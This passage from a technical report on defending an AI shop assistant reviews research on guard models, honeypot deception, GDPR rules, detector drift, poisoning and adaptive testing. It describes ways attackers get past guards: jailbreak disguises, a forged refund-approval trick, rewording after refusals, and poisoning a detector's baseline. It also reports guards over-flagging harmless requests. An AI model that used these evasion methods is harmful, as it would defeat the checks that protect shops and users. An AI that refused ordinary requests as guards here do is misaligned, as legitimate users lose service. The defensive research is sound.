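Language can also affect the error rate. In Jin's smaller test, Google's guard model ShieldGemma-2 flagged 62% of the harmless requests in Chinese. The test had only 42 harmless requests across all languages, so this result suggests a problem but is not a reliable estimate. Jin also reports that the router gave overly high scores to harmless technical questions in Chinese.

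Evidence about ethnic and social groups comes from neighbouring fields. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested hate speech classifiers. One language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers changed only the group in otherwise identical sentences, so the model was reacting mainly to the wording. People who use reclaimed slurs among themselves would still trigger more false alarms.

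*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that language models also refuse some harmless prompts because they mention a prominent identity group. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), however, models almost never refused users who wrote in a dialect, and more often refused users who stated that they belonged to a group. The dialect writers also received less cautious content. An operator therefore cannot assume that the same groups will always face more alarms, or that fewer alarms mean better treatment.

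Persistent profiles could make such differences worse. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) studied refusals by placing a short biography of the user before a sensitive request. The paper notes that memory features may carry a user's identity from one conversation to the next, so a bias triggered by one remark could affect later requests. An actor profile would add to the bias if it stored each biased flag as evidence.

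None of these studies measured an actor profile directly. The shop can look for the problem by comparing false-alarm rates across customers' languages, account types and tasks. The overall average will hide errors in a small group, so the shop needs enough legitimate sessions from each one. For example, if it has 50 confirmed legitimate sessions in Polish and none triggered a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 6%.

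### Probing and misleading suspected attackers

Some researchers propose keeping suspected attackers talking instead of refusing them. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) adds a second model that asks bait questions. This model sorts the user's message into one of thirteen sensitive subjects and judges what the user seems interested in doing, such as making something or distributing it. It then writes a related question that seems to offer progress but contains no usable instructions. An attacker who answers reveals more about their goal, and another model judges whether the next message is dangerous. A filter also rewrites the main model's replies to remove harmful details while still making them look like partial answers.

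Wu and colleagues' system had a defence rate of 98.05% on a collection of human-written jailbreak conversations plus an automated attack method, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. They define this rate as the share of all requests the system handles correctly, which includes letting harmless ones through. But the test had no harmless requests, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. They call the paper a very simple preprint and promise larger tests. They have no evidence yet for their claim that the system preserves the experience of legitimate users.

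It is also unclear how well the bait worked. Wu and colleagues report an attractiveness score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. They say the score measures how effectively the bait lures users, which would make 0.08 a poor result, but they also define 0 as clearly following the bait, which would make it a good one.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) goes further and misleads the suspected attacker. One agent delays its replies and keeps them vague. Another writes long, professional-sounding answers that suggest the attack is about to succeed but give nothing useful. A third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the others. The system becomes more deceptive as the conversation looks more malicious.

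Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on four models with 100 attack conversations of three to ten messages. The average attack success rate ranged from 5.7% with GPT-4 to 14.0% with Llama 3.1. They report an average reduction in attack success of 68.77% compared with four other defences, all of which work by changing the prompt. Compared with only the best of those defences for each model, the reduction was 37% to 64%. HoneyTrap misled the attacker at least once in 53% to 67% of conversations.

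The test on legitimate users consisted of 100 conversations about ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and programming. With HoneyTrap running, judges gave the replies average scores between 7.06 and 8.39. Li and colleagues conclude that the defence does not reduce quality, but they give no scores for the same models without it. They also do not report how many harmless conversations triggered misdirection. Ordinary tasks would rarely trigger it, and the test included no borderline conversations.

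The paper's examples show how difficult borderline cases can be. It describes a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless. In its sample attack, the user asks about holding politicians accountable, then about investigating substance abuse among leaders, and finally requests a false article about a president. A journalist could send every message except the last. In a similar conversation, the system put the probability of malice at 55% by the third message.

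The main objection to deception is that legitimate users may believe it. Unlike a refused user, a misled user has no reason to look elsewhere. A nurse given a deliberately vague answer about a dose could act on it, and a shop customer falsely told that a refund is on its way may stop pursuing it. At a precision of 8.3%, the shop would deceive about eleven honest customers for every attacker. Misled customers also cannot appeal, because the deception works only if nobody reveals it.

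Jin's router reduces the potential harm by using a decoy model that closely resembles the real one. The two models' answers to harmless requests agreed 92.9% of the time, so a customer sent to the decoy by mistake would usually get the normal answer. Planting false credentials in every reply cut a simpler decoy's agreement to 7.6%. Planting them only in replies to suspicious requests, and wording them more naturally, raised agreement to 88.9%. About one answer in nine still differed, and users could not tell which.

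A shop could get most of the benefit of bait by asking questions openly. Asking who approved a refund draws out an attacker's story just as well, without telling honest customers anything false. Deception is easier to justify in a separate system that ordinary users have no reason to enter, such as the decoy servers that Pasquini and colleagues built to study attacking agents.

### Notice, appeal and data protection

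A user who does not know about a restriction cannot challenge it. In a February 2026 forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a paying Codex user wrote that the service had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found the older model's name. This is one person's account, but it shows how silent restrictions can leave honest users looking for faults in their own equipment. Attackers can read the same logs, so leaving a restriction unannounced does not reliably hide it from them.

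The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 covers this kind of monitoring. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of an individual, including reliability and behaviour. An actor profile attached to a customer's login would normally fit that definition, but a technique profile that describes only how an attack works would not. The logs used to build a technique profile may still contain personal data.

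Under recital 49 of the GDPR, network and information security is a legitimate interest for processing personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. An operator that relies on this interest must still consider users' rights. Under Article 21, users can object to profiling on this basis for reasons relating to their situation, and the operator must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

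Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

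Asking a clarifying question or ending one chat about a parcel is unlikely to have a significant effect in this sense. Suspending an account that someone needs for paid work is much more likely to. The shop therefore has a legal as well as a statistical reason to involve a person before it suspends anyone, and that person must be able to change the outcome. If reviewers merely confirm hundreds of automated suspensions a day, the decisions may still count as solely automated.

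If an operator makes decisions covered by Article 22, Articles 13 and 15 require it to disclose this and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They do not obviously require it to publish its thresholds or the phrases it searches for. The shop could tell a suspended customer that the account repeatedly tried to obtain refunds with approvals that staff had not issued, and give the dates. An honest customer could respond to that accusation, and an attacker would learn little from it because they sent the messages themselves.

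A fair appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision and who can see the conversation, the reason for each flag and any link to another account. A reviewer who sees only a high risk score has little basis for disagreeing with it. While the appeal is open, the shop can often let the customer view orders and request legally owed refunds through staff, and block only the assistant from making payments.

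When an appeal succeeds, the shop should remove the mistaken flags from the customer's profile. Otherwise, the same evidence will count against them again the next time they write. The shop should also correct the labels in its training data and check whether the same rule has affected similar customers. Successful appeals give only a minimum count of false alarms, because many people will buy from another shop instead of appealing. Reviewers can estimate the rest by examining a random sample of restricted sessions whose owners never complained.

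## Updating and testing the profile against attackers who adapt

Suppose the shop retrains its guard on the refund session, and alarms about forged approvals fall from forty a week to five. The attackers may have given up, or they may have found a wording that the guard misses. The shop cannot tell which from the alarm count, so it needs a record that does not depend on the guard, such as a list of refunds paid without a staff approval on file. If those refunds have fallen too, the update probably worked.

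A profile can become less useful in four ways. Attackers may adopt techniques it does not cover, or use its refusals to learn how to avoid it. Legitimate customers may start asking for different things. Someone may feed misleading examples into the learning process, so that updates make the profile worse.

### New techniques and ageing detectors

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts by date, from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

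Most of the jailbreaks in this test follow a simulated timeline. About 3,000 of them came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers drew ten templates for each simulated day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and combined each with a different harmful request. Real attackers may change techniques faster or slower. The test also doesn't include attackers who adapt to the detector.

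Weekly retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even without new human labels. Each week, the detector labelled the latest prompts, and the researchers retrained it on those labels and all the earlier data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining with human labels for every prompt gave the same result.

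Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if nearly all of those labels are correct. When the detector started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with retraining and 2.0% without it, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also caught only 9% and 12% of two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from its data. If such attacks appeared in live traffic, the detector would label most of them harmless and then train on those mistakes.

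Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate search for new techniques. It starts with prompts whose replies a moderation tool has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the disguise from the harmful request, and the system tries the same disguise on ten other harmful requests. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the disguise as a jailbreak. This search caught 40% of one unfamiliar kind of jailbreak and 59% of the other. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so it is better suited to finding cases for analysts than to labelling training data automatically.

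A moderation tool would probably not flag the refund session, because a polite approval contains no harmful text. The shop could start with refunds that have no approval on file. It could replay those conversations on a test copy of the assistant, changing the goal to a voucher or a free replacement. If the trick works for those goals too, the shop has found a technique to profile.

Gradual change in attacks may also show in the logs before the detector misses many of them. In the 2023 data, the detector's lowest scores for jailbreaks declined slowly over the months. An operator can watch for the same decline in the scores of confirmed attacks and retrain the detector before those scores fall below the threshold.

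### Six updates to a guard in production

The Sangfor guard that Ming and colleagues describe has been learning from its failures in production since April 2026. Analysts supply new disguises. Failures on new subjects are found by searching for clusters of unfamiliar conversations or are reported by customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard was allowing requests for gambling help. A person must confirm the failure before an update begins, which accounts for the two hours of human work in each round. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

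To choose training examples, the system then has the current guard classify each generated example eight times. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or classifies with low confidence, along with a smaller number of easy ones. In the gambling update, leaving out the easy examples lowered recall from 98.9% to 89.9% and raised the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 8.8%.

A new version goes into production only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95% and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model on all the data kept so far, so it can discard a bad update without carrying its errors into the next one.

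Between April and June, 15 threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language the generating models handle poorly, and analysts took it over after two failed rounds.

Ming and colleagues report F1 scores for the original guard and six successive versions, but they give recall and false-positive rates for only two of the updates. Recall can still be worked out for three test sets that contain only attacks, reproduced from published research. With no harmless prompts to flag, precision is 100%, so recall is

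$$R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}.$$

This gives the following recall on attacks that use classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical notation as a disguise:

| Version | Threat added | Classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| 1 | Classical Chinese | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| 2 | False territorial claims | 85% | 77% | 55% |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 95% | 85% | 60% |
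| 4 | Help with gambling | 90% | 80% | 59% |
| 5 | Role-play | 87% | 96% | 63% |
| 6 | Mathematical notation | 89% | 94% | 86% |

The guard's recall on an attack technique rose sharply when an update covered that technique, and mostly stayed high afterwards. Updates covering other techniques helped somewhat with role-play but hardly at all with mathematical notation. After five updates, the guard still missed more than a third of the attacks that used mathematical notation, because none of the updates had covered them.

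Of the two updates with published false-positive rates, the gambling update mainly helped the guard catch more harmful requests, while the role-play update mainly reduced false positives. The gambling update raised the share of harmful gambling requests caught from 42.6% to 98.9% and cut the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged from 17.8% to 1.5%. For role-play, the original guard already caught 97.4% of harmful requests, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The update left recall almost unchanged at 97.7% and cut the false-positive rate to 1.7%.

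These rates would not apply to ordinary traffic, because Sangfor built the tests largely from harmful requests that its guard had missed and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged. This makes the original guard look worse than it would in normal use. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it could not yet learn the refund trick as a sequence of six messages.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

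Every refusal gives an attacker some information about the defence. If the shop blocks messages that paste back an approval its assistant wrote, the attacker can try a paraphrase. The log may then show several refusals, each followed by a change to the part that triggered it, and finally a version that gets through. Across many accounts, risk scores may start to bunch just below the alarm threshold. Alarms for the technique may also become less frequent soon after an update while the losses continue.

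The operator can keep scores and matching rules out of its refusals, and can first label sessions in which an attempt succeeded after several refusals, since they show which changes worked. An attacker with enough attempts may still work out the rule, so important actions need checks that work even when the attacker knows about them, such as checking staff records for the approval.

The shop might also widen its matching rule to catch paraphrases. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* analyses the trade-off this creates in image defences such as Blacklight, which match two queries when the distance between their features is within a threshold $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ catches attackers who make larger changes, but it also matches more pairs of unrelated legitimate queries.

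The proof assumes that converting queries into features stretches the distance between any two of them by a factor of at least $K_L$ and at most $K_U$. The defence can then catch a change $\delta$ only if its length is at most $\tau/K_L$. Let $M$ be the average distance between two legitimate queries, and $F$ the share of legitimate pairs that match by mistake. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, implies that $\tau$ is at most $K_U M/(1-F)$. The detection rate $D$ therefore satisfies

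$$D \le \Pr\left[\lVert \delta \rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-F}\right].$$

This limit falls when the attacker makes larger changes or when legitimate queries lie closer together. It is too loose to help an operator choose a setting. Allowing false matches to rise from 0.1% to 1% increases the largest possible threshold by only 0.9%.

The paper's experiments show the trade-off more directly. In tests of two image defences, each gain in detection brought more false matches, and the trade-off worsened when the attacker made larger changes to the image. Larger changes also made the attack harder, because the answers the attacker received were less useful for deciding how to alter the image next.

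The paper tested only images, and several of its assumptions fit text badly. It models the attacker's changes as random noise, whereas a person rewords a message deliberately. It also assumes that distances between features follow distances between inputs, but in text, adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a new wording can keep the same meaning. Rewording may not slow an attacker the way large changes to an image do, although the synonym test by Chang and colleagues suggests that rewording can weaken some attacks.

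The trade-off still applies to text, because widening the threshold can only add matches, whatever the similarity measure. It may be severe for a shop where many customers ask the same questions. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of stored messages. If two unrelated messages match once in a million comparisons, a new message compared with 600,000 unrelated ones has about a 45% chance of matching at least one, assuming the comparisons are independent.

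Checking claims against records, rather than comparing wording alone, can avoid some of these false alarms. Many honest customers mention an approval, but few cite one that is missing from the staff records. A rule that flags these missing approvals can catch paraphrases without treating every similar question as a retry.

### Changes in legitimate use

In December, the shop might extend its return period from thirty days to sixty. Thousands of customers would then ask for refunds on older orders, and a guard trained in the summer would flag these requests as forbidden. The log would show alarms rising on the day of the change, many of them from long-standing customers, and reviewers would clear most of the cases. A new group of customers or a new tool for the assistant can have a similar effect.

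Retraining on old labels would not fix this. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, which is reasonable for a request for help building a weapon. But a request to refund a 45-day-old order is against the shop's rules in November but allowed in December, so the shop has to store each label with the policy in force at the time and review the affected labels when the policy changes.

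It can also run a new baseline silently beside the old one for a few days and compare their alarms before switching. Reviewers need to read a sample of the sessions that only the old baseline flags, since attackers may use a busy sales period as cover. Updating the baseline automatically every night would take less work, but it would let outsiders influence what counts as normal.

### Misleading examples in the training data

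Poisoning means adding examples to a learning process to change what it learns. Suppose 50 of the shop's 100,000 daily sessions include a request for a sample approval. On the surprise scale used for the clerk's assistant, $-\ln P$, such a request scores 7.6. An attacker then runs 500 harmless sessions a day that ask for a sample approval and stop. Once the baseline includes these sessions, the request scores 5.2. If the alarm threshold is 6, the real attack no longer triggers it.

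Counting each account once would make this harder. If the 500 sessions came from ten accounts, the score would fall only to 7.4. The attacker could open more accounts, but that would cost more and might reveal that the accounts are linked.

An attacker can also try to make the guard block honest customers. For example, they might send hundreds of obvious attacks that all contain the sentence "where is my parcel?" If the shop labels those messages as attacks and trains the guard on them, the guard may learn to treat the sentence as suspicious.

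Poisoning may appear in the logs as a burst of similar sessions from new accounts shortly before an update. After the update, scores may drop for one technique while staying steady for the rest. The operator can check for such a drop by running each new version on a fixed set of confirmed attacks and legitimate sessions that live traffic cannot alter. It can also hold new data for a few weeks before using it in an update, since the accounts team may discover a fraudulent refund only after the guard has labelled the session harmless.

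Retraining a detector on its own labels is particularly exposed to poisoning, because an attack that fools the detector once enters the training data as a harmless example. Piet and colleagues found that slow change kept this from happening by accident, but they did not test deliberate poisoning. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make their system hard to poison. Their system also trains on examples it generates from confirmed failures, so most live traffic never enters the training set directly. They did not test this protection against an attacker. A reviewer could still confirm a misleading set of examples, especially if they relied on a summary from a model that the attacker's text had manipulated.

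### Training an attacker and a guard together

A guard that learns only from real failures can improve only after some attacks have succeeded. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated attacker to look for failures in advance. The attacker keeps a collection of disguises, which grew from 50 to 200 during the experiment, and uses the guard's responses to choose what to try next. The guard trains on the results, and the attacker then searches for weaknesses in the updated version.

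The guard started as Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model, and trained for 20 rounds of 500 examples. Half were disguised prompts and half were the originals. Nine in ten were harmless, so the guard had to learn that an unusual form alone does not indicate an attack.

The final guard had an average recall of 95.0% on nine collections of harmful prompts, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. A guard trained on a fixed set of examples from the final attacker reached only 89.6%, which suggests that letting the attacker respond to each new version helped. The final guard passed nearly all ordinary test questions but wrongly flagged 20% of the prompts in the hardest collection of harmless ones.

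The harmless training examples mattered a lot. The guard flagged 41% of that hardest collection when trained without the disguised ones, and 75% when trained with no harmless examples. Recall rose in both cases, so a developer who tracked only recall would have mistaken these versions for improvements.

Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on families of attack kept out of training. The share that got past fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. It fell only to 38% when the attacker could not use the guard's responses to improve its collection of disguises, and to 49% when that collection stayed fixed at 50. Training against a growing variety of attacks therefore gave some protection against unfamiliar ones. These attacks did not adapt to the guard, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

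*DARWIN* and Sangfor's system used different tests, so their scores do not show which is better. *DARWIN* can find a weakness before an attack harms any customer, but only if its simulated attacker can produce that attack. Sangfor's system can learn from anything its staff notice, though sometimes only after the attack has worked. An operator could run simulated attacks between updates and use confirmed failures to decide which weaknesses matter most.

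The simulated attacker's task is also narrower than the refund customer's, and in some ways easier. It gets up to 60 attempts at each harmful request in the main tests and loses nothing when the guard refuses, since it has no account to lose. It also has no payment card that could link its attempts. It only needs to get one prompt labelled safe, so it never has to build trust over several messages, split a task between accounts or get a refund paid. Nor does it try to poison the guard's training data. Actor profiles rely on behaviour that this attacker doesn't show, so a good result against it is weak evidence about them.

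### What adaptive evaluations found

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers bypassed all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time. In an April 2026 test of nine configurations, only output filtering in application code withstood the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues do not describe any of the twelve defences as remembering past attempts, so their result does not show how much a record of them would help. A defender could use such a record to limit retries or close accounts, which would make an attack harder. But it would help little against an attacker who can keep every message's score low.

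### A test protocol

A team can begin testing its profile by splitting its data by date. For example, it trains on sessions up to the end of June, fixes every threshold, and tests on sessions from July onwards. A random split would put copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, and would let the detector learn from attacks later than those it is tested on. The legitimate sessions have to come from the same periods as the attacks, or the detector may learn to recognise a season or a product launch instead of an attack.

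The shop also holds out whole techniques from training. If it removed only the refund version of the forged-approval trick, the detector could still learn the trick from sessions about vouchers. The unseen variants in *Rapid Response* were a narrower test, because they altered techniques that the defence had already observed. Qi and colleagues group attacks by how they work instead of by their wording, remove close matches from training and review the remaining ones by hand. They also use harmful requests that the guard has not trained on, so that it can't succeed by remembering the topic. The shop can report results for known and held-out techniques separately, because a combined average would depend on how many of each it included.

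Test attackers need to see the same refusals as real users and have time to respond to them. A test that replays old attacks credits the defence with stopping people who had no chance to adapt. Testers also need to report the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The full defence should run during these tests, including any retry limits and account closures, and some test attackers should be able to open new accounts. Otherwise, the test cannot measure how much a record of past behaviour slows attackers down.

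Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as automated ones, and telling them how the defence works. They also warn that the models many researchers use to judge whether an attack succeeded can be fooled. For the shop, a payment in the test system is better evidence of a successful attack than a model's verdict on the conversation, and people can check less clear cases.

Measuring false alarms requires real legitimate sessions with all their messages in order. Sessions assembled from unrelated prompts, as in the Gandalf estimates, do not reveal mistakes that repeat for the same user. Testing an actor profile also requires the user's earlier sessions, because the profile's errors may appear only after months of use. The sample should include people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as the supervisor who asks for a sample approval.

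The results should include the number of attempts per success. Suppose 3,000 test attempts produce 60 successes without the profile and 12 with it. The average rises from 50 attempts per success to 250. This average can hide an attacker who needs 200 attempts to find a trick that then works every time, so the shop should also report how many attempts came before each attacker's first success. It should count attackers who never succeed separately. Qi and colleagues record each unsuccessful attack as 60 queries, the maximum allowed, which understates the effort if the attacker would have needed more.

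For each attack that would have succeeded, the shop reports how many messages the user sent before the alarm and how many remained before the harm. The results have to include missed attacks and late alarms. If the shop averaged only the early alarms, a detector that gave five messages' warning in one attack and missed nine others would appear to give excellent warning.

The shop also records how many different legitimate users it wrongly blocked, for how long, and in which groups, because an average error rate would hide a few customers who lose access every week. Running the same test without the profile shows how many of the stopped attacks and blocked customers are due to the profile rather than the ordinary guard. The next update needs fresh sessions and new held-out techniques, because developers who keep adjusting a guard to the same test will eventually overfit it to that test.
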